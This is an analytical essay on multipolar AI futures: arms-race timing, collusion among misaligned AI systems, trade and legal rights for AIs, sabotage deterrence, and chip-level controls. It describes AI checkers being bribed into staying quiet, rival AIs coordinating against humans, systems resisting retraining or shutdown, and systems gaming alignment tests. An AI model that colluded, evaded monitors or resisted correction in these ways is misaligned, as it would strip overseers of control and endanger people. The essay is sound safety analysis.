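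But a leader may need only one generation, rather than several, to make a decisive attack possible. Developers can also improve the software around a model without retraining it, and future systems might learn new skills while they run. Hardware shortages slow everyone down, so they protect the balance only if they hold back the leader at least as much as the followers. A leader that already had most of the chips would benefit from a shortage.

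The third reply is that even if growth is fast, the leading system may not know it is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a system that is certain the gap is six months but thinks it has only a 50 percent chance of being the leader. Suppose an attack takes one month to prepare and a defence takes half a month. If the system is ahead, its attack will work, because its rival won't have a defence until six and a half months have passed. If it is behind, its attack will come seven months after its rival's takeoff began, not counting the takeoff time that both need, and the rival will have had a defence ready for most of that period. Uncertainty about which system leads therefore lowers its chance of success from 100 percent to 50 percent. The real leader might also attack it first, which makes preparing a defence more attractive.

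More rivals strengthen this effect. An attacker has to divide its resources among them, and one completed defence denies it total victory. If the attacker had a 92 percent chance of defeating each rival independently, it would have about a 72 percent chance of defeating four rivals and a 47 percent chance of defeating nine. Its chances would be much better if the same lead or the same software flaw worked against all of them.

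Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making AI systems less certain about their position and their rivals' capabilities. This is risky because, as Goldstein also argues, wars become more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win, and uncertainty makes such disagreements easier. Uncertainty would also make it harder for systems that are behind to notice in time that the leader's advantage was growing. It probably helps most when an attack would otherwise clearly succeed, and does more harm when the systems are so close in capability that each might wrongly expect to win.

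### How close is the race in 2026?

Cotra estimated in June 2026 that the top three companies were "within a few months" of each other, which is the best available figure for the lead. The gap seems to have stayed about that size for a couple of years, through several generations of models, which is some evidence that an early lead doesn't automatically grow. It also shows that followers have so far kept pace without attacking anybody.

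The figure is limited because it compares companies and because outsiders may not be able to test a company's best system. Cotra suggests that a leading company might keep its most advanced AI for internal use, speeding up its own research while its public products still looked much like everyone else's. Its lead could then grow considerably before the public comparison showed it.

The other limitation is that a lead in months is a poor guide to relative strength unless we know the doubling time. Rapid gains on cyberattack tests show that some abilities are improving quickly, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement is due to AI doing the research, since developers have also been adding chips and training data. A better measure would compare how quickly the same researchers, with the same hardware, made progress with and without AI's help. It would also have to cover whole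 research projects, because AI may speed up coding without shortening other steps, such as a three-month training run. If coding takes a tenth of a project and nothing else speeds up, writing code ten times as fast shortens the project by only about 9 percent.

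## Would the systems check one another or combine, and where would that leave people?

Yudkowsky thinks people would not benefit even if several AI systems held comparable power for years. In *AGI Ruin*, he predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He also expects that plans to play AI systems off against each other would fail once the systems can reason about each other's code.

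His objection is that strong systems with different goals could reach deals they trusted, and that people could not become a party to those deals. Systems that didn't like each other could still make a deal if each expected to gain more from it than from a fight.

### How rivals could come to trust a deal

Yudkowsky gives an example of how an AI could collude with the one it is meant to check, even if they want different things. An AI that wants only paperclips checks the designs of one that wants only staples, and people hope it will report anything dangerous because it has no interest in staples. The designer could commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that let its designs through. If the checker could confirm this by reading the designer's code, it would gain far more by keeping quiet than people could offer it.

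Very simple programs can already make deals like this. Suppose two programs both follow the rule "hold back if the other program's text is identical to mine, and otherwise attack". Both will hold back, and neither gains by changing its rule, because any change would make the other attack. But nobody can yet reliably predict from a large model's weights what it will do in a new situation. A system could also show its rival one set of weights and run another. Inspection therefore looks plausible mainly for systems that understand neural networks far better than we do, which is the kind Yudkowsky has in mind.

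The systems could also merge their goals. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis describes rival AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems about as capable as people across most tasks) building a successor that serves all their goals, then handing it everything they own. Suppose two systems, A and B, control 60 and 40 percent of all resources, and their chances of winning a fight match those shares. If a fight destroyed a fifth of everything and the winner took the rest, A would get 48 percent on average and B 32. Both would do better with a successor that divided the resources 60–40 between their goals.

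Ruthenis suggests giving the successor a weighted sum of the rivals' goals, but this could leave one rival with nothing. If each unit of resources can make one paperclip or one staple, a successor that maximised 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × staples would make only paperclips. To avoid this, the systems would have to fix each rival's share of the resources or agree to a lottery. Each might also try to sabotage the successor while they were building it. Ruthenis expects them to succeed, since people sometimes manage to negotiate treaties. The result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although none of the rivals would have won.

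On this account, people couldn't join because they can't specify their own values precisely or check whether the successor had them. One of the systems could help them, but it would have little reason to. With twenty equal members, each gets 5 percent, and a twenty-first would cut that to about 4.8. People wouldn't have to offer much to make up for such a small loss, but it would have to be something the systems couldn't simply take.

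A stranger possibility is that the systems cooperate without communicating at all. Suppose people keep two systems apart, and each can either join a plot against people or report it:

| | B joins | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
| A reports | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by reporting. But A might think that B is reasoning about the problem in the same way and will reach the same answer. If A thinks their choices will match with probability *s*, joining is worth 10*s* and reporting is worth 4*s* + 12(1 − *s*). Joining is better when *s* is above two-thirds.

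Ruthenis argues that *s* would rise as the systems improved, because there is only one reality and good reasoners therefore end up reasoning alike. On this view, people would be left out because they reason differently. Many decision theorists reject the step from "our choices will match" to "I should join", because A's choice doesn't cause B's. Better reasoning also doesn't put the two systems in the same position, just as two excellent negotiators can make different choices because one has more to lose.

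Shared training is a more ordinary reason to expect AI systems to behave alike. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their systems may pick up the same habits long before they reason perfectly. But those habits could include suspicion. In Chupilkin's experiment, for example, two copies of GPT-5 ended up in conflict in 95 percent of games.

Similar training could also give several systems the same unintended goal, which they could pursue together with little need for a deal. And a system that checks another's work may miss a danger because both have the same blind spot, leaving the people who rely on the check exposed much as they would be if the systems had conspired.

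Ruthenis finds code inspection and matching reasoning plausible but thinks the argument doesn't need them. Powerful groups that hate each other often combine against weaker ones, as rival oligarchs do when they exploit the same population. Ruthenis attributes this to the powerful talking to each other much more than to the weak.

A hypothetical tribe has land that two hostile industrial nations want. The tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, and the nation considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times, and in one argument it hints at the offer to gain an advantage. The rival becomes suspicious, so the trap is worth less. Eventually the rival makes a better offer in talks the tribe doesn't attend, and the two nations divide the land, though neither planned this at the start.

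The gap would be much wider with AI systems. If people met each system once a week and two systems exchanged a message every second, the systems would exchange about 600,000 messages between meetings. This is a good reason to expect people to get bad terms, but it doesn't show that they would get nothing. If people had an AI system they could trust, it could also negotiate for them at the same speed.

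### Rivals who divided other people's land

European powers fought each other for centuries while conquering much of the rest of the world. Their hostility did not stop them from cooperating against weaker parties when it suited them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they and the United States agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. In 1900, eight powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising. By 1917, six of the eight were at war with the other two.

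Rivalry between stronger powers did sometimes help weaker countries. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent between British and French colonies, though it gave up territory to both. Ethiopia bought rifles from competing European suppliers and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. But the rivalry would not have saved either country without a government and an army able to take advantage of it.

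The comparison may make cooperation among AI systems look too easy, because European diplomats had centuries of experience dealing with each other. It may also be too comforting, because colonisers often wanted local people's labour and so had a selfish reason to keep most of them alive, however badly they treated them. An AI system that wanted only land and electricity wouldn't have that reason.

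### Why the systems might stay enemies

An AI system trying to turn everything into paperclips and one trying to turn everything into pencils can't both succeed. Even two versions of the same model might work against each other, if an update changed the goal slightly and achieving the new goal would leave the old one completely unmet. People would be only one threat among many to each system. If one system came close to taking over, all the others would have reason to help people stop it.

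The arrival of new rivals could also push systems to attack too early. Suppose ten systems would each have an equal chance of winning the struggle after a takeover. One of them has a 1 percent chance of overpowering people now, so its overall chance of success is 0.1 percent. If its chance of overpowering people doubles every year while the number of systems grows by half, waiting six years raises its overall chance to about 0.6 percent. If the number of systems doubles every year while its chance of overpowering people grows by only half, waiting even one year lowers its overall chance to 0.075 percent. In the second case, the system might attack at once, although it would almost certainly fail. People would then see a series of failed attacks and could respond before a stronger system tried.

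But systems with incompatible goals can still do better by making a deal than by fighting. A war would destroy resources that both systems want, so the paperclip system should accept a fair share rather than fight, however much it wants the rest. Whether the systems stay enemies depends mainly on whether they can trust each other to keep such a deal.

There are good reasons to doubt that the systems could combine. They would face the commitment problem again, and the first to betray the rest might gain a decisive advantage. A system might also try to win people's trust by exposing a rival's plot.

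These obstacles apply most strongly to a lasting alliance, but a plot against people only has to last until people can no longer resist. The systems can then go back to fighting each other. If they had a 5 percent chance each year of reaching a workable deal against people, they would have a 64 percent chance of reaching one within twenty years. Distrust between the systems could give people valuable time, but relying on it for decades would be unwise.

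A reader who replied to Ruthenis expects the systems to split into two camps. Systems that care about people to some extent would naturally join together, as the Allies did in the Second World War, and the rest would form an opposing alliance out of necessity. This could protect people well if enough systems belonged to the first camp.

### How many aligned systems would people need?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for many systems depends on the same condition. Their example gives each system a 10 percent chance of being aligned, but people may need more than one aligned system:

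| Aligned systems needed, out of twenty | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 11 | Less than one in a million |

If people need five or more of the twenty systems to be aligned, a single system gives them better odds. With a thousand systems, the aligned share would almost certainly be between 7 and 13 percent. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on whether roughly a tenth of the systems could protect people from the rest.

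The table again assumes that the chances are independent. Suppose instead a 50 percent chance that all the developers succeed or fail together because they use the same methods. The chance of at least one aligned system then falls from 88 to 49 percent, but the chance that a majority are aligned rises from almost nothing to 5 percent. Similar training is therefore worse for people if one aligned system would be enough, but better if they need most of the systems to be aligned.

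One aligned system might be enough to protect people while they can still switch the others off, because it could warn them about a plot without having to defeat anybody. The other systems could try to keep it from finding out, or confuse people with false accusations. If eighteen misaligned systems each had a 10 percent chance of making a false accusation, people would hear at least one about 85 percent of the time, so they would need a way to check what they were told. Once people could no longer shut the systems down, a warning would help much less, and the aligned systems would need enough strength to fight or bargain on people's behalf.

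The coalitions that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend might help people even if most systems were misaligned, because one side might need the chip factories and power stations that people run. But different companies and governments might back different systems, much as rival colonisers found local allies. The winning system would also have little reason to keep its promises once its own robots could run the power stations, so people would do better to insist on receiving benefits before the victory.

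### A balance that holds and still harms people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems, but accept that a single system could be safer if many systems would often come into conflict. People would take the risk of a misaligned single system once, but the risk of war among many could last as long as the balance of power did.

Suppose people start with an 88 percent chance of safety among many systems, compared with 10 percent under a single system, but having many systems brings a 2 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. After about 108 years, their chance of having survived among many systems falls below 10 percent. At 5 percent a year, this takes about 42 years. If the risk of 2 percent a year ended after the first decade, people would still have a 72 percent chance of survival, so the argument for many systems depends heavily on whether the danger fades.

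Peaceful competition could also reduce the influence of AI systems whose goals protect people. Suppose aligned systems hold 10 percent of all resources and spend part of their income on people's welfare, while their rivals don't. Because of this spending, the aligned systems grow by 90 percent a year and their rivals by 100 percent. The aligned systems' share falls to about 6 percent after ten years, 4 percent after twenty and just under 1 percent after fifty, even if nobody attacks them or changes their goals.

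An aligned system could avoid losing its share of resources by investing everything now and helping people later, but only if people can survive the wait. If it helped people now, its total resources would keep growing even as its share fell, so it could still feed and house everybody if the other systems left it alone. The falling share is dangerous mainly if the aligned systems have to outweigh the others in a fight or a negotiation.

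Some of the harm might come from growth. Computers turn the energy they use into heat. People currently use about 20 terawatts, and after ten doublings, energy use would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would make the planet disastrously hot. A system that stopped growing to prevent this would fall behind its rivals while the planet heated up anyway. The systems might agree on a limit, but they would probably base it on how much heat their machines could tolerate.

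Competition might instead make the systems treat people better. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines several superintelligences that each control an area and can take whatever the people there produce. If one takes everything, people move to a rival's area and bring some of their productive capacity with them. A patient superintelligence might therefore take less so that people stay.

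In Thompson's model, let *S* be what the superintelligence gets in the year it takes everything, *s* what it gets each year after people leave, and *T* what it gets each year by taking only part. If it values next year's income at δ times this year's, it takes only part when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With *S* = 100, *s* = 20 and *T* = 60, it holds back if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's.

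This protection fails if the superintelligences collude or people can't leave. Mines and farms are also harder to move than people. Thompson finds that even a single superintelligence would limit what it takes from people under the same condition, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more, though he thinks they would still be worse off than with several. In the model, much of people's protection comes from the value of their work, so it would disappear if machines could replace them cheaply.

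### Could trade make peace worthwhile?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* begins with the present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. An owner has good reason to replace or retrain a misaligned system, and a system that expects this has good reason to resist. They give the conflict these payoffs:

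| | People leave AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

In this game, people "attack" by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like Chupilkin's, so each side has reason to attack.

People could promise not to switch AI systems off, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that the systems would believe them, because people would give up a lot by keeping the promise. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on small trades. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce the trade if either side didn't deliver. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001,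 slightly more than a successful attack.

That total ignores discounting, which means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000, so attacking would still be better.

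How patient a system must be depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, it would be patient enough if it valued next year at a little over 80 percent of this year, but with one trade a year, it would need to value next year at more than 99.94 percent of this year. Larger gains from each trade would also reduce the patience required. The article's numbers are only illustrations.

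A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total to each side. Trade might end, for example, if a machine could do people's work more cheaply.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even if AI systems were better at everything. An AI that is short of computing power might pay a person to do repairs, even if a robot it steered would do them better, because steering the robot would use computing power it needs for its main goal. Economists call this comparative advantage. It could keep trade between people and AI systems going for a long time, since an AI's time becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more capable.

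But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living. If the land and energy that support one person could run machines that did twice as many repairs as that person, the AI would gain by taking the land and energy. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy might seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They also accept that trade would not restrain a system powerful enough to defeat people at almost no cost. Their proposal mainly concerns systems near human ability, though they think the incentives could last well beyond that.

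A rival AI system could also end the trade by attacking people first. This risk doesn't appear in the article's game, which treats all AI systems as one player. With ten systems, each might fear that another would seize everything people owned, and so try to seize it first. But the other nine would lose a trading partner if one attacked, so they might defend people. Whether they did would depend on how much they gained from trading with people, compared with dividing people's property among themselves.

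Even profitable trade doesn't remove the danger that one side will attack out of fear. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better than attacking only when the other side is more than 50 percent likely to trade as well. At 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17 percent. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would also help by showing AI systems that people intended to cooperate.

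*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems would have another reason to keep such a bargain, because property rights would protect them from each other as well as from people. But as with Hanson's proposal, the systems could drop the parts of the bargain that protect people.

The essay would also give each AI inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. That could prevent people from retraining or shutting down a dangerous system. Salib and Goldstein are more cautious and would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities fully private. They worry that such rights could let the systems quickly become much more powerful, or hide how powerful they had become. But these restrictions would work only while people could still detect and stop a system that broke them.

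## Can a balance be maintained on purpose?

Trade, law and fear of retaliation might each restrain AI systems for a while, but fast growth or a deal between the systems could undo all three. Some writers therefore want people to maintain the balance deliberately, through laws, treaties or threats. This would still be stability without central coordination only if each party acted for itself and nobody managed the result, as when states arm against a stronger neighbour. A market that has many firms because a competition authority broke up a monopoly depends on central intervention.

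Most proposals for AI are closer to the competition authority. This may be better for people, because a regulator can protect customers, which rival firms have little reason to do. But it gives up the original hope that AI systems of similar strength would make an authority unnecessary. The balance would also depend on how quickly the regulator reacts, since a fast-growing leader could outgrow its rivals during a six-month investigation.

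### Spreading access

Broad access needs the least central coordination. Developers would have to sell or publish their models, and governments would mostly have to avoid obstructing them. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) wants as many people as possible to have capable models, so that those defending a website have tools as good as the attackers'. Naam thinks competition between companies that keep their weights secret already makes a monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models reduce the risk further. Customers can also switch between language models more easily than between operating systems, so an early leader should find it harder to lock them in.

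This would shorten the time followers need to copy the leader and let defenders start work earlier, but attackers would get the same models. Naam accepts that there will be accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects, but points out that the printing press and the internet brought these too and still improved life overall. In a comment on the July essay, a reader named Rod Deyo suggests imagining a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison doesn't fit software, where a fix can reach everyone within days, but it fits biology better. If AI let an attacker design a virus in a day and a defender design a vaccine just as fast, the defender would still need months to make the doses.

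Naam would also like different developers' AIs to check one another. Suppose three models each catch 80 percent of the dangerous flaws in a fourth. If they miss flaws independently, together they catch 99.2 percent. But if there is one flaw in ten that none of them can detect because they learned from similar data, they catch only about 90 percent, and adding more checkers hardly helps. That is still a worthwhile improvement on 80 percent for little effort. The main obstacle may be that developers would have to let rivals' models examine their own, which could make their models easier to copy.

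In July, Naam put the burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous to spread, and asked them for extremely strong evidence instead of hypotheticals. In November, Naam was asked what evidence would change this preference for many AIs, and answered that it would be really believing that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". But that answer covers only a single model. In a world of many AIs, several models could also threaten humanity by acting together, even if none could do so alone. It would also help to say in advance which test results would count, because the clearest proof of an extinction risk would come too late to act on.

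### Rules for the leading company

Broad access doesn't address models that developers never release. For this case, Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. A second proposal would require companies to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training in a different loyalty.

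The selling rule would keep a lead from compounding. In the earlier example, a three-month lead grew to a year's worth of progress because the follower got the same fourfold speed-up three months late. If the follower could buy access to the leader's model immediately, both would speed up together and the lead would stay at three months' worth of progress, which the follower could cover in about three weeks. But the leader could charge a high price or keep most of its computing power for itself. If the follower could get only enough access to double its research speed, it would still fall behind by two months' worth of progress every month.

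Selling access to the leading model also doesn't create an independent rival. Customers would be safer only if the model didn't secretly favour its maker. Training it to obey the law is meant to prevent that, and could protect people even if one company's AI dominated all the others. The training is therefore more a way to reduce the danger of losing the balance than a way to maintain it.

The selling rule would require companies to give up an advantage they spent heavily to get. It could also let a dangerous ability reach customers as soon as the developer's own staff began using it. The other rule, obedience to the law, moves power from companies to whoever writes and interprets the law. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks it more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies, which could let the executive branch decide the models' goals. Both rules would also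 depend on an authority, because a third party would have to verify that companies were following them.

A more direct way to preserve a balance would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange precisely and conflicts with preventing AI takeover, because a tighter race leaves less slack for work on alignment and control. A company with a six-month lead can spend five months testing a worrying model and still be ahead, but a company with a two-week lead can't. A close race may therefore make each company's AI more dangerous, even as it protects people from one company's dominance. Regulators could reduce the conflict by requiring every company to run the same tests, since none would then fall behind by running them.

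### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

States might also try to stop each other from getting too far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start with espionage, move on to covert action such as cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and bomb data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this is already the default, and that states should make it more stable.

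The threat of sabotage works mainly by denial. Suppose a state can spend 10 on a project with a 50 percent chance of bringing it a dominant position worth 100. The project's expected value is 50, so it looks like an excellent investment. But if the chance that rivals would sabotage it is above 80 percent, its expected value falls below its cost, even if nobody punishes the state afterwards.

This kind of deterrence would take a lot of work to maintain. States would have to tell each other what would trigger each step of escalation, and leave their AI projects open to sabotage. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and might allow inspections. But if a rival state can sabotage a data centre, thieves can probably steal model weights from it too. Stolen weights would help followers catch up, but they would also give powerful models to people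 whom nobody had agreed to trust.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through attacks | 60% |
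| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. Even if each were 80 percent, the product would be only 51 percent. Delaney collects arguments for and against each claim, and many of the doubts are about when to attack, whether anyone could see the danger in time, and whether an attack would work.

A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but progress in AI has no obvious line to cross. A state could expand its computing power by 5 percent at a time. No single step would seem worth a war, but 48 of them would multiply the total more than tenfold. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. Russia can't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never did so. Small acts of sabotage could also show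 a rival the limits before anyone fired a missile.

Rivals would need to see the progress to respond to it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A better training method, for instance, may leave no visible trace. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

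Disabling a rival's AI may also be difficult. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A threatened state could also put data centres underground or spread training across many sites. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that even within the United States, American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped control. They might struggle to locate it, and backup generators kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. A foreign attacker would not need a court order, but it would have the same trouble finding the hardware and would also face active defences.

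Delaney answers that computing power is still concentrated, that moving it underground would take time and money, and that a rival might only need to plant malicious code, or claim to have done so, to make a state distrust its own models. These points make some delay plausible, but it is much less clear that attacks could hold a determined state back for years.

Mazarr's most basic criticism is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to remain able to strike the other's AI first. A state that got far enough ahead might also be able to block the attack meant to stop it, so each side would want to act early. Both problems resemble the fear of surprise attack described above. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

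Under MAIM, states deter each other by threatening to destroy each other's AI projects, so it is not a balance among AI systems. The systems don't have to want anything, watch each other or hold back. If MAIM worked perfectly, there might be no superintelligences to balance. The threat also depends on people being able to stop the systems. Once two rival states relied on AI to run their armed forces, each could still try to sabotage the other's systems, but neither would be well placed to deal with both sets of systems if they worked together. Cotra warns that American and Chinese military AIs might cooperate against both governments even if they had different goals.

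### Why each side might prefer sabotage

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other's progress and makes its own infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of trying to slow AI down. One advantage of resilience is that a state can start building it alone. But it doesn't stop the leading state from growing stronger, so Mazarr's confidence rests largely on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, without suddenly giving anyone an overwhelming advantage.

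The promises are the weaker part. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the two countries as a series of games. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma played once, economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the rivalry worse.

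The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often makes cooperation easier by giving each side something to lose later. The reason may be that advantages in AI accumulate, so a side that loses an early round may never be strong enough to punish the winner. Root is more hopeful about a version that adds risks from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, because these risks can create conditions for cooperation as they build up.

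A related game shows how. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these payoffs to represent the view that they are arguing against:

| | B doesn't race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't race | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

Here A does better by racing, whatever B does. Now suppose racing also gives a country an expected loss of 1.5 from accidents with its own hastily built AI. If B doesn't race, A gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by waiting, so it should wait. If B does race, A gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by waiting, so it should race too. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but it lasts only while each side believes the other is holding back. If the expected loss were more than 2, neither country would want to race even if the other did.

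Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real risks are large enough that racing isn't in anyone's interest. These games show what follows from such beliefs but don't measure the risks themselves. The games also treat each country as a single player, although an AI company may gain most of the profits from racing while everyone shares the danger.

### Building limits into the chips

If restraint depends on what each side believes about the other, reliable inspection could support it better than promises. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing a security processor together with each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had been used for without revealing everything else its owner was doing, or block computations that broke an agreed rule. If two blocs didn't trust each other's designs, each could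 supply its own processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same output.

They describe several ways to use this and related measures to preserve a balance of power between states:

| Measure | How one side could still pull ahead |
|---|---|
| Cap the size of training runs | Invent better algorithms |
| Cap total computing power in data centres | Use the same hardware more efficiently |
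| Cap what models can do in tests | Run more copies, or hide abilities from the tests |
| Share the leading models | Run the shared model on more hardware |
| Let each bloc veto the others' training or computing | Train on chips outside the system |
| Do all frontier work in one joint project | Run a secret project |

Suppose both sides obey the same hardware cap, but each year one doubles what it gets from each chip while the other increases it by 50 percent. After three years, the first side gets about 2.4 times as much as the second from the same hardware. A cap therefore slows the growth of a gap but doesn't prevent it.

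Aarne and Petrie compare the mutual veto to a less violent version of MAIM. A lagging state could switch off much of the leader's AI hardware without bombing it, and could use that power to negotiate for slower progress or a share of the technology. Unlike an ordinary promise, the agreement could also hold after one state pulled ahead. If the chips accepted new rules only when all the parties had signed them, that state couldn't cancel the agreement on its own. This would ease the commitment problem, at least until the leader had made enough chips of its own outside the system.

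The system would depend on people watching the chip factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be more than 99 percent. A secret training project needs many chips, so sampling could work well against it. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

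The leader would give up the most, because it would have to slow down or share its technology. A leading state would probably prefer to guarantee only that it won't threaten other states' survival, for example by promising not to develop defences that make their nuclear weapons useless. Lagging states would do well to bargain early because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, they might be too weak to demand anything better by the time an unforeseen weapon made such a promise inadequate.

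Hardware limits would restrain AI systems directly, whoever set their goals, provided that the systems needed the controlled chips and couldn't defeat the protections. But the limits would require an international body to oversee chip production and track the chips. If one set of rules governed every important chip and only a joint decision could change those rules, the arrangement would come close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since the coexistence of many AI systems would depend on a common authority that controlled their hardware.

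### Promising not to use an advantage

A leader that refused to limit its growth could still try to convince others that it would never use its strength to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might do this, and find that it would be difficult if everyone is certain the country will gain overwhelming power. Penalties that look serious now may seem trivial to a country that no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Its intentions may also change, because governments change and power may make aggression more tempting.

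Suppose an aggressive leading country expects to gain 100 by crushing its rivals later. It could spend 20 now on a show of goodwill, avoid an early attack by those rivals and still come out 80 ahead, so the gesture wouldn't prove that its intentions were peaceful. A penalty only for breaking its promise would work better, but it would have to exceed 100, and somebody would have to impose it on a country that had already become dominant. Patell and Guest consider having the leader place valuable assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. They think this is more promising than relying on reputation, but speculative.

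The leader could also build AI systems that lacked the abilities needed for conquest, or that refused to help with it. Rivals would then have to verify that the systems they knew about had these limits and that the leader had no hidden systems. The limits would also have to survive each new generation, since a system that refused to attack might still help build a successor that didn't refuse. But locking a rule into every future generation would be dangerous, because people might be unable to correct a badly chosen rule.

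Restraint looks easier when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance of each of three things: that AI could bring overwhelming power, that the leader would then get it, and that the leader, if so, would use it to destroy others. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. If the rival would attack at any risk above 10 percent, reassurance that lowered the last figure to 30 percent would prevent an attack by reducing the combined risk to 7.5 percent. If the rival were certain of the first two, the leader would have to lower the last figure to 10 percent or less. Patell and Guest therefore think several imperfect measures together might prevent a war, even if none of them would fully convince anyone.

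Changing intentions would be a bigger problem for AI systems trying to reassure each other than it is for governments. A government usually takes years to change its character, but an owner could retrain a peaceful AI system within days. A rival would have to trust both the system and anyone able to alter it.

### Holding back a good system too

Measures that stop a harmful system from dominating can also stop a well-meaning one from removing harmful rivals. A cap on computing power or a threat of sabotage applies whatever the leading system's goals are. Suppose the strongest of ten AI systems would protect people, while one of the weakest is developing a weapon to kill them. The limits that keep the strongest system from taking over may also keep it from disarming that weaker system in time.

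People could make an exception for a leader they trusted, if they had a good way to tell which leaders deserved that trust. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that the leader is aligned, and they have a test that 95 percent of aligned systems and 10 percent of misaligned ones pass. If the leader passes, the chance that it is aligned rises to about 80 percent, which still leaves a one-in-five chance of handing the world permanently to a misaligned system. If half of all misaligned systems passed because they could recognise the test and behave well during it, a pass would raise the chance that the leader is aligned only to about 45 percent.

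A strong reason to keep the limits is that people might be able to relax them later but could not expect to undo a takeover. However, this argument holds only if people use the extra time to develop better tests and the harmful systems don't do irreparable damage in the meantime.

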